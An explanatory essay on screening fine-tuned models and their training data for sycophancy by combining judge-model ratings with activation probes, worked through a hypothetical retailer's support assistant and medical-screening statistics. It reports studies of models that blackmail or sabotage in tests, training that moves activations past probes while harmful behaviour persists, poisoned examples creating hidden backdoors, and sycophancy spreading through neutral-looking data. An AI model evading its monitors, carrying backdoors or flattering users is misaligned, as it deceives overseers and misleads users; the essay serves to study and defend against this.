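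Public health programs use a similar sequence. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* explains that HIV programs usually start with a test that misses very few infections, then confirm the positives with one that raises very few false alarms. Programs can afford an expensive confirming test because few people need it.

Anthropic has built a system of this kind to block requests for help with weapons of mass destruction. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that monitors every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a language model trained as a classifier. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, but the complete system would have refused only 0.05%. Blocking everything the probe escalated would have meant refusing about 110 times as much.

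Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a system that sets two cut-offs for a probe's reading and uses a language model, which takes more compute, only when the reading falls between them. A provider could likewise set two cut-offs for projection shifts and run its targeted tests only when a shift falls between them.

### Weighing both results in one score

A likelihood ratio is the number of times more often a result occurs in bad models than in sound ones. In the example, a flag from the judge has a ratio of 0.6 / 0.02 = 30, and a clean judge score has a ratio of 0.4 / 0.98 ≈ 0.41. For the internal signal, the ratios are 8 for a flag and about 0.22 for a clean reading. If the errors are independent, the provider can multiply the ratios:

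odds that the model is bad = (10 / 990) × judge's ratio × internal signal's ratio

When both signals flag a model, the odds are (10 / 990) × 30 × 8 ≈ 2.4 to 1, or a probability of 71%.

| Result | Bad models | Sound models | Probability that the model is bad | Blocking pays if a miss costs at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flagged | 4.8 | 2.0 | 71% | 0.4 false alarms |
| Behavior only | 1.2 | 17.8 | 6.3% | 15 false alarms |
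| Internal only | 3.2 | 97.0 | 3.2% | 30 false alarms |
| Both clean | 0.8 | 873.2 | 0.09% | 1,100 false alarms |

The best simple rule therefore depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is twice as bad, as it is for the retailer's hosted assistant, the provider should block only the models that both signals flag. If it is 25 times as bad, as it is for the retailer's published weights, the provider should follow the judge alone. If it is 1,000 times as bad, as it is for the medical triage model, the provider should block any model that either signal flags, and even a model with two clean results is only just safe enough to release.

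A weighted score is more useful when it reflects the size of each reading. The yes-or-no rules treat a projection shift just above the cut-off the same as one three times as large. McIntosh and Pepe (2002), in *Combining several screening tests*, proved that the best possible score is the probability of disease given all the results, because no other way of combining those results catches more cases at the same false-alarm rate. They also note that binary regression can estimate the weights from examples whose true status is known.

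For the retailer, the regression could take the form

log odds = a + b × judge score + c × projection shift

Fitting a, b and c requires many assistants already known to be sycophantic or sound, and a team with only a dozen would get unreliable weights. The formula may also be too simple. *A procedure for determining whether a simple combination of diagnostic tests* (2008) notes that linear scores of this kind can fall short of the theoretical best. Cunningham and colleagues found that equal weights were close to optimal for their probe and classifier. They chose the weights on the same data they used to measure success, so the reported benefit is probably somewhat too high. Equal weights are still a reasonable starting point for a team with little data.

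### When the signals make the same mistakes

Newman and Kohn (2018), in *Multiple tests and multivariable decision rules*, write that dependence between tests is probably the norm in medicine. Fanshawe and colleagues describe patients who took a stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test caught nine of ten cancers. If the errors had been independent, following up a positive result on either test would have caught 99% of cancers. But the second test missed the same patient as the first, so detection stayed at 90%, while false alarms rose from 129 to 177 among 1,299 patients without cancer. Ten cancers are too few to show that repeating the test never helps, but assuming independence clearly overestimated detection in these patients.

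The retailer's two signals could also be wrong for the same reasons. If the test prompts contain no review threats, a tendency triggered by such threats may not appear in the answers or the activations. If the judge selected the answers used to build the trait direction, its errors can affect both signals. Harmless fine-tuning can also change both the assistant's tone and its activations.

Both signals can miss the same problem. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues found that ordinary chat rarely exposed the models that praised only Anthropic's researchers. No white-box tool helped either, so adding an internal signal would not have improved detection.

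*Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease in sheep, gives formulas that allow for shared errors. Let d₁ and d₂ be the two detection rates, and let ρ be the correlation between the two results among bad models. Then

covariance = ρ × √(d₁ × (1 − d₁) × d₂ × (1 − d₂))

detection by "both" = d₁ × d₂ + covariance

detection by "either" = d₁ + d₂ − d₁ × d₂ − covariance

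The same formulas give each rule's false-alarm rate if the provider enters the two signals' false-alarm rates and their correlation among sound models. When the correlation is unknown, Fanshawe and colleagues suggest trying a range of values. The table does this for the 1,000 models.

| Correlation | "Either": caught | "Either": wrongly blocked | "Both": caught | "Both": wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
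| 0 | 9.2 | 117 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 9.0 | 113 | 5.0 | 6.1 |
| 0.3 | 8.6 | 104 | 5.4 | 14.5 |
| Highest possible | 8.0 | 99 | 6.0 | 19.8 |

The internal signal catches 8.0 bad models on its own. If the two signals' errors are independent, adding the judge under the "either" rule catches another 1.2, but a correlation of 0.3 between the errors halves that gain to 0.6. At the highest possible correlation, the gain is zero because the internal signal already catches every bad model that the judge catches.

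A correlation of 0.3 between the two signals' errors harms the "both" rule more, because the rule then wrongly blocks about seven times as many sound models as it would if the errors were independent. The probability that a model with two flags is bad falls from 71% to 27%. A provider that still multiplied the likelihood ratios would count much of the same evidence twice.

Some limits hold however the two signals are correlated. According to *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias*, the false-alarm rate of the "either" rule is at most the sum of the two separate rates, which is 12% here. The detection rate of the "both" rule is at least the sum of the two detection rates minus one, which is 40%.

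### Choosing a second signal that makes different mistakes

Judge models tend to make the same mistakes, so a second judge adds less evidence than an independent one would. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so by the formula for effective sample size, the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that adding a second random seed raised this by only 0.11.

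An activation probe may complement a judge better than a second text classifier does. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe and two text classifiers on about 7,000 attempts to obtain weapons information. The probe's scores correlated less with the larger classifier's scores than the smaller classifier's did. Combining the probe with the larger classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers.

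Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested monitors on seven kinds of failure that the monitors had not been trained on, including extreme sycophancy. A text classifier caught 39% of the bad conversations on average. Adding two detectors of unusual conversations, one of them based on activations, raised this to 45%, a larger gain than they got from a classifier with 20 times as many parameters. But an unusual conversation can be harmless, so such detectors can raise false alarms about anything new.

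Both studies concern individual conversations, so they are only indirect evidence about screening whole models, but they suggest that a provider should choose a second signal partly by what the first misses. In AuditBench, the agent did slightly worse overall with summaries of Petri's longer conversations than with ordinary chat (30.9% against 35.5%). With the summaries, it found deference to users much more often, but found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 with chat alone. A provider could benefit from running both kinds of investigation separately.

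### Measuring the overlap on models with known traits

To estimate the correlation, the retailer could fine-tune assistants on chats that it knows to be good or bad and run both tests on each one. Suppose it trains 50 sycophantic assistants and gets these results:

| | Internal signal flags | Internal signal clean |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 27 | 3 |
| Judge clean | 13 | 7 |

The judge catches 30 of the 50 and the internal signal catches 40. If their errors were independent, both would flag 24 and both would miss four. They actually both flag 27 and both miss seven. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* measures dependence by subtracting the expected rate of agreement from the observed rate. Here that difference, the covariance, is 27/50 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.06. Dividing it by √(0.6 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 0.196 gives a correlation of about 0.31. With only 50 assistants,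 the true value could be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.6.

The correlation between the two signals depends on which assistants the team tests. If some learn blatant sycophancy and others only slight sycophancy, both signals will tend to catch the blatant cases and miss the slight ones, so they will be positively correlated. The team should therefore try to match the mixture it expects in practice. AuditBench's models are publicly available, but only four of the 56 defer to users. Sheshadri and colleagues also refined their tools on six of the 14 behaviors, including deference, so the other eight are a fairer test of those tools.

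Shared false alarms are harder to measure because they should be rare. If the errors were independent, both signals would flag only 0.2% of sound assistants. If the retailer trained 100 sound assistants and none triggered both signals, the rule of three would show only that the rate was below 3%. Lowering that limit to 0.2% would take about 1,500 sound assistants with no shared false alarms. An easier check is to compare the raw readings. If sound assistants with higher judge scores also tend to have larger projection shifts, the team shouldn't treat two flags as independent evidence. However, a correlation among typical readings may not hold for the extreme ones that trigger flags.

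The targeted test can also share errors with the original judge test. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests are positively dependent, the second catches fewer of the cases the first missed. In the example, 3.2 bad models pass the judge test and reach the targeted test only because of the internal signal. If the targeted test caught half of these instead of 90%, the total caught would fall from 8.3 to 7.0, still well above the 4.8 caught by the "both" rule. The provider should therefore measure how well the targeted test performs on models that passed the judge test.

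### What to do in each of the four outcomes

If both signals are clean, the retailer should release the assistant. A provider that screens many models should also run the targeted test on a random sample of those with two clean results. Otherwise it won't learn how many bad models produce two clean results, and it will overestimate its detection rates. Fanshawe and colleagues describe the same bias in medical studies that confirm the diagnosis only in patients who test positive.

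If both signals flag the assistant, the team should hold it and run the targeted test to find out which situations make it sycophantic. At a base rate of 1% and a correlation of 0.3, the probability of sycophancy is 27%, just short of the retailer's one-in-three threshold. But at a base rate of 10%, which may be more realistic for the retailer, the probability is about 80%. Unless the targeted test gives a clear reason to doubt the flags, the team should amend the chats and retrain.

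#### Internal signal only

The team should first run the targeted test. If the assistant fails, the team can act on the bad answers. If it passes, the probability that it is sycophantic falls from 3.2% to 0.34% at a base rate of 1%, or from 27% to 3.6% at a base rate of 10%. The team can then hold the assistant back, release it to a few customers under close monitoring, or release it to everyone.

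Suppose a two-week trial with one customer in ten costs $500 in staff time, and a sycophantic assistant would do $1,600 of damage, a tenth of the usual amount, before the staff noticed. If p is the probability of sycophancy, the expected costs are

- hold: (1 − p) × $8,000
- limited release: $500 + p × $1,600
- full release: p × $16,000

Full release is cheapest when the probability that the assistant is sycophantic is below about 3.5%, holding is cheapest above 78%, and the limited release is cheapest in between. After a clean targeted test, the retailer should release the assistant to everyone if the base rate is 1%. If the base rate is 10%, the limited release is slightly cheaper. These figures assume that the limited release would expose a sycophantic assistant. Because it covers only a tenth of the messages, a rare failure takes longer to appear, so the staff would need to read the riskiest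 conversations closely.

A limited release makes sense when each bad answer does little harm and the developer can withdraw the model. A developer that plans to publish the weights can host the model first and publish them after the trial. For medical triage, even a small trial could kill someone, and a probability of 0.34% is above that model's threshold of 0.1%. The developer should hold the model, but could still run it on real cases without showing anyone its answers, then compare those answers with the staff's decisions. This kind of trial, which Cunningham and colleagues call a shadow deployment, would not put patients at risk.

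#### Behavior only

When the judge flags a model but the internal signal does not, the flag is often a false alarm. In the example, 17.8 of the 19 models with this result are sound. The team should first have people read the flagged answers and check them against the care labels and refund rules. If the judge misread them, the team can correct the ratings and clear the assistant without relying on its activations.

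If the answers really are bad, a quiet internal signal seldom justifies release. Suppose the review of flagged answers confirms every correct flag and reduces the judge's false alarms from 2% of sound models to 0.1%. Even at a base rate of 1%, every 1,000 models would then include 1.2 bad models and 0.9 sound ones with confirmed bad answers and a quiet signal. The probability that such a model is bad would be 57%, well above the retailer's threshold. The simplest explanation for the quiet signal is that the trait direction doesn't capture this failure.

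The team might still release the assistant if the bad answers were rare and mild, or if the original model gave them just as often. Both reasons come from the answers; the low sycophancy reading is more useful for finding the cause. If the assistant approved the hot wash because it had the wrong label information, a low reading would fit that explanation, and correcting the product data might work better than retraining.

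### Retraining until a signal turns clean

After a failed test, the team will probably remove some chats, retrain the assistant and test it again. Suppose none of the changes works, so every new version is still sycophantic, and the judge misses 40% of sycophantic assistants independently each time. The chance that at least one of five versions passes is

1 − 0.6^5 ≈ 0.92

If some changes do work, a pass is stronger evidence that the model is sound. If each new version has an independent 50% chance of being sound, a version that passes is sound with probability 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.20) ≈ 71%, whether it is the first attempt or the fifth. But real attempts are seldom independent. Four failures in a row suggest that the changes aren't working, which is a reason to distrust a pass on the fifth.

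Training the model to pass the test is much worse. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, imagines training methods that produce an aligned model 10% of the time. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. If developers discard models that fail and try another method, the chance that a model that passes is aligned is

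(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

If developers instead penalize failure during training, and a small change is enough to make a misaligned model pass, the chance that a passing model is aligned probably stays near 10%. The post acknowledges that saving the test for the end helps much less when the test is weak. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance to only about 2%.

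*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested how this pressure affects an internal signal. The researchers took models that complied with harmful requests and trained them so that probes for harmfulness would stop firing. When the probes stayed fixed, the training penalty fell to zero, but the harmfulness score of the models' answers stayed above 0.40. Training had moved the activations across the probes' boundaries without removing the harmful behavior, so a team relying on those probes would have missed it.

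When the researchers kept updating the probes during training, behavior improved. In a separate honesty experiment, the best version raised a model's score from 0.47 to 0.75. New probes could still detect harmful and dishonest answers after training, so training had not removed this information from the activations. However, many answers from the less harmful models were garbled or evaded the request, and a team looking only at harmfulness scores would miss this.

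The training method also matters. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) found that probes kept working much better after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers than after the same kind of training guided by an ordinary text classifier. Supervised fine-tuning, which the retailer uses, showed no such advantage. When researchers could retrain the probes, keeping extra ones in reserve helped little, which is another reason for the retailer to rebuild its sycophancy direction after each round.

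Behavioral tests can weaken in the same way. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios resembling a test in which models sometimes committed blackmail or sabotage. The best of these datasets cut misbehavior on the test from 22% to about 3%, but this kind of training didn't reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits. A much smaller dataset, in which Claude advised users about their ethical dilemmas, improved the test score as much and did better on a broader assessment. Without the separate audits, the two approaches would have looked equally good.

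The retailer should therefore keep one test out of both training and model selection. The test could combine messages from the 2,000 chats the retailer set aside with new review threats written by someone who hasn't seen the development tests. The team shouldn't use the results to choose which chats to remove, set cut-offs or pick the best of several versions. Removing the chats with the highest projections onto the sycophancy direction, for example, also trains the model against that direction, even though the training penalty doesn't include it.

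Improvement on a held-out test is better evidence of a real change in a model than improvement on the scores developers worked to raise. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods that improved results on several safety benchmarks at once. The strongest methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not optimized for.

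Repeated testing makes a set of tests less reliable, and this happens faster when the tests are few or similar. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay on catching misalignment through many overlapping checks, suggests that developers with a full set of excellent tests might repeat the cycle thousands of times without much harm. With only two or three tests and bad luck, a few rounds could select a model that evades them. The retailer's situation is closer to having two or three tests, so it should use the held-out test only once it has chosen a version to release. If that version fails, the team can study why, but it will then need a new held-out test for the next version.

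## Which signal should flag training data

The retailer's team also has to decide which of the 20,000 support chats to train on. Removing a sound chat usually does little harm, so the threshold formula can give a much lower threshold for removing a chat than for blocking a release. If leaving in a bad chat does ten times as much harm as removing a sound one, the team should remove any chat whose chance of being bad is above 1 / (1 + 10), or about 9%.

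The team also has less evidence before training, because there is no fine-tuned assistant to question. The judge can only read what human agents wrote, and the activations can only come from the original model. Both signals are therefore predictions about what training will do, and the judge loses the advantage of rating the answers that customers will get.

A filter that is too broad can delete many sound chats. Suppose 2,000 of the chats are bad, and a filter flags 80% of those (1,600) and 10% of the sound ones (1,800). By the 9% rule the team should delete every flagged chat, but the rule treats all sound chats as equally expendable. If only 40 chats concern burns from a faulty heated blanket, a filter that responds to apologies might remove 30 of them, because the agents probably apologized in most. The assistant would then have ten examples of a conversation in which a bad answer could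 be dangerous.

Even deleting training data at random can make a model's answers more misaligned. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, fine-tuned four models on 1,000 ordinary conversations. Three of the four gave more misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions when a random half of the conversations was deleted than when all were kept.

### Scoring chats with a trait direction

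In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed using persona vectors to score training data. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, compare this score, the projection difference, with other methods. The original model processes a customer's message with the agent's reply, then the same message with a reply of its own. The score of a chat is

projection difference = (activation on the agent's reply − activation on the model's own reply) · trait direction

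The score subtracts the projection of the model's own reply because training changes a model little if it already answers in the same way. Suppose an agent's approval of the hot wash has a projection of 6.4 along the sycophancy direction, while the model's own reply, which corrects the customer, has a projection of 3.6. The score is 2.8. An apology for a lost parcel might have a higher projection, 7.0, but if the model would have apologized too, with a projection of 6.7, the score is only 0.3. The team can rank single chats by score, or average the scores to compare whole datasets.

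Kowal and colleagues scored 1,000 examples in 142 seconds, or in 57 seconds when they left out the model's own replies. Influence functions, which use gradients to estimate how much each example affects a model's behavior, took about 1,160 seconds. At 142 seconds per 1,000 examples, the retailer could score all its chats in about 47 minutes.

To test the rankings, they took four datasets in which half the examples were bad, removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained the model. This usually reduced the unwanted trait substantially, with broadly similar results for sycophancy and "evil". The activation scores worked best when the training data resembled the test situations. They were much less reliable for faulty math solutions, where plain projections sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all. The retailer's chats resemble the behavior it worries about, which favors using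 activation scores.

Heavy filtering doesn't always hurt. From a set of real conversations written by volunteers, Kowal and colleagues kept only the 5% with the lowest projections along the "evil" direction. The model trained on that 5% scored 0.8 out of 100 for evil, compared with about 2.3 for training on the full set, and did equally well on a test of conversational ability. However, both evil scores are very low, and a general test of conversation wouldn't show whether the model had lost the ability to discuss a rare subject such as faulty blankets.

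Su and colleagues report that shifts along the evil direction predict how strongly a model expresses the trait after fine-tuning. They compared two health datasets, one of incorrect advice and one that GPT-5 wrote in an openly malicious character. The malicious data produced a larger shift and more evil answers. But they measured the shift by comparing the fine-tuned model's answers with the original model's, so they had to train the model first. The result links activations to behavior for one trait, two datasets and one model. It doesn't show that a score taken before training would have predicted the outcome, and a judge could easily have spotted the malicious dataset.

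Villegas-Suarez and colleagues scored data before training by running their false but harmless answers through the original model. The projections for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism rose as the answers became more wrong, as did misalignment after training.

The scores failed a harder test. For each of 12 facts from recent news, the researchers had a model write two datasets that asserted the same false version. For the first, they told the model to state the falsehood and never admit that it was false. For the second, they gave the model a description of a coherent world in which it was true. They removed these instructions before fine-tuning. The first dataset caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, but the two had similar projections on every trait. The projections reflected that the answers were false but did not predict how much misalignment they would cause.

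### Tracing latents back to documents

SAE latents can also be used to score text. In August 2026, Vetter and colleagues studied 23 latents that could make a model misaligned when they steered along them. To find the kind of writing that activates each latent, they ran a million web documents through the models and ranked the documents by the latent's average activation. Many of the top documents concerned fictional villains, domination or coercive control. Latents for sarcasm activated on mocking prose about many subjects.

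The developers haven't published the models' pretraining data, so the researchers used an open collection as a stand-in. A highly ranked document therefore activates the latent, but the model may not have learned the latent from it.

They also fine-tuned models on the top 1,000 documents they had found for each latent. This raised the latent's activation in 21 of 23 cases but did not reliably cause misalignment. For three of the latents, they had GPT-4o-mini tidy the documents into prompts and replies while preserving the human author's content and tone. Misaligned answers stayed below 5%, and the model with the highest rate also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. When GPT-4o-mini instead wrote new prompts and replies based on the documents, the rate in Gemma 3 27B reached 10.4% with less than 10% incoherence. Pairs based on random documents produced a rate of 4.0%.

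This evidence is thin for judging a single support chat. A chat in which a customer explains that a violent former partner has been ordering goods in her name might strongly activate a latent for coercive control, even though the agent's reply is what the assistant should learn. The experiments also used at least 500 documents at a time, so they can't show what any one document contributed. The retailer's chats are human-written, like the documents that did little harm, but they already consist of messages and replies. Vetter and colleagues couldn't tell whether that format or the model-written phrasing caused the difference in harm.

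### Judges that read the examples

A judge model can identify bad examples very well when they look bad. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. They ranked the mixture by several methods, removed each method's top 6,000 examples, and retrained.

| Method for choosing what to remove | Share of bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
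|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Influence functions | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Change in activations after training | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Judge model | 97.3% | 0% |

Influence functions removed more of the bad advice than the activation method did, but the model retrained after influence-function filtering was about twice as misaligned as the one retrained after activation filtering. The number of bad examples a filter catches is therefore an imperfect measure of how well it reduces misalignment.

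Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reached the opposite ranking on a subtler problem. After preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, OLMo 2 7B complied with some harmful requests if they came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Goodfire removed the 30,000 most suspicious of about 378,000 pairs and repeated the training. Choosing the pairs with a probe cut harmful answers by 63%, more than a judge or a gradient-based method did, without lowering scores in mathematics or instruction following. Running the probe cost about $30, compared with $500 for the judge.

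The judge rated toxicity in general, while the researchers built the probe from the exact failure, by comparing answers from before and after preference training. That explains much of the probe's success, but it also means nobody could have built it before the first training run.

Chen and colleagues tried to predict the outcome of training just by reading the data. An AI agent samples a dataset and describes anything that might corrupt a model, and a second step rates how strongly and broadly the data push toward misbehavior. A simple statistical model combines these ratings with how often each problem usually arises and how prone the original model is to it. On models and datasets it had not seen, the system had an AUROC of 0.801, while leading language models asked to forecast the outcome directly scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

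Using these forecasts to remove examples also reduced misalignment on multiple-choice questions, but in longer test conversations with GPT-4.1 the benefit was within the margin of error. Reading the data can therefore give a useful early warning without activations, though it gives weaker evidence that deleting particular examples will help.

The retailer's judge should also look specifically for agents who gave in to customers when they should have refused. A general harm filter would pass nearly every support chat, since an agent who approves a refund too readily isn't saying anything dangerous. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues screened their false news with Llama Guard, a safety classifier, and with GPT-4o as a judge of harm. The two flagged at most 2.2% and 1.2% of any false news dataset, respectively, though they caught 76% to 99% of the examples in openly harmful medical and financial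 data.

### When nothing in the text looks wrong

Sometimes no rubric will help, because a trait can pass from one model to another through data that seem unrelated to it, which researchers call subliminal learning. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) cites Alex Cloud and colleagues, who showed that this can happen when the model that writes the data and the model that trains on them share a base model. For example, one of Minder and colleagues' models got its preference for cats from number sequences in which a judge would have found nothing to flag.

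Human agents wrote the original chats, so those chats don't carry this risk, which arises when the model writing the data shares a base model with the assistant. But suppose the team has an earlier, sycophantic version of the assistant write 5,000 more chats about parcel tracking. Every chat could pass review, and training on them could still make the new assistant more sycophantic. The team should therefore test the model that writes the chats as well as review the chats themselves.

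Sycophancy has spread through ordinary-looking data in a real training process. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying et al., 2026) measured how often OLMo 3 7B abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. The rate rose from 12% to 32% during preference training. Only 11 of about 260,000 training pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those showed the model abandoning a correct answer.

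The cause seems to have been which models wrote the answers. In nearly half of the pairs, the preferred answer came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. On the same test, the larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers brought it down to 0.6%.

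Blank and colleagues then used Goodfire's method to find the responsible pairs, but removing 60,000 of them did not reduce the sycophancy. A judge would have done no better, since it found agreement with the user in 5.9% of preferred answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. The sycophancy was spread so thinly across the data that about 75,000 randomly chosen pairs could produce all of it. The retailer faces less of this risk because it uses supervised fine-tuning. When the researchers trained the model that way on the preferred answers, sycophancy rose by less than half as much.

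Rosser and Lee had similar trouble with a model's everyday habits, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. Fewer than 0.2% of the training documents contained such wording. Even so, removing the 10% that any method ranked highest generally worked no better than removing 10% at random. Of the seven habits they studied, filtering clearly affected only the refusal of harmful requests. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned most of the others as part of a general assistant character, which almost any chat data would bring out.

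*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Anthropic, October 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026) reported that poisoned examples with little or no effect on their own can create a hidden backdoor once someone adds clean examples of the same kind.

### Ranking, reviewing and retraining

The retailer can use the internal score to decide which chats to read first. It would compute the projection difference for all 20,000 chats and pass the top 1,000 to a judge with a rubric about giving way. People would then read the chats that the judge flags, and any on rare subjects, before deleting any. This protects the complaints about blankets, and a reviewer can often rewrite a bad reply instead of deleting the whole chat.

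The reviewers should also read a random sample of the chats that ranked lower. If 10 of 500 are bad, about 380 bad chats probably remain among the other 19,000, and the team should review more of the list or build a better direction.

Reading a chat can't establish how it affects a model, so the last step is to compare small training runs with and without the flagged chats. The team also needs a third run that leaves out the same number of chats at random, because training on less data can itself change a model. In the financial-advice experiment, random removal cut misaligned answers from 18.7% to 13.9%. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) uses the same control to test whether some bad examples matter more than others.

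Suppose the team trains three copies of each version and gets these average judge scores for sycophancy:

| Training data | If the flagged chats matter | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| All chats in the trial | 38 | 38 |
| Flagged chats removed | 27 | 33 |
| Same number removed at random | 37 | 33 |

The messages should use the support desk's own format, as in the release tests. The team should also measure projection shifts, because OpenAI's toxic persona latent responded when 5% of the training data was bad, before the model's answers showed any effect.

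A trial can be too small to show an effect. In the experiments by Blank and colleagues, sycophancy grew with the number of training pairs, so training on 2,000 chats might look harmless even if training on 20,000 would not. If the model trained on all the trial chats is no more sycophantic than the original, the team can't tell whether removing the flagged chats helps and should repeat the trial with more data.

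If removing the flagged chats works no better than removing random ones, the tendency may be spread across the dataset, and the team should look at where the chats came from. The answers in the OLMo 2 data came from twenty models, and Goodfire cut the harmful behavior by 84% by dropping every answer from the worst four. The retailer could average the scores for each support agent, remove the chats of the agents who gave in most often, and run the trial again.
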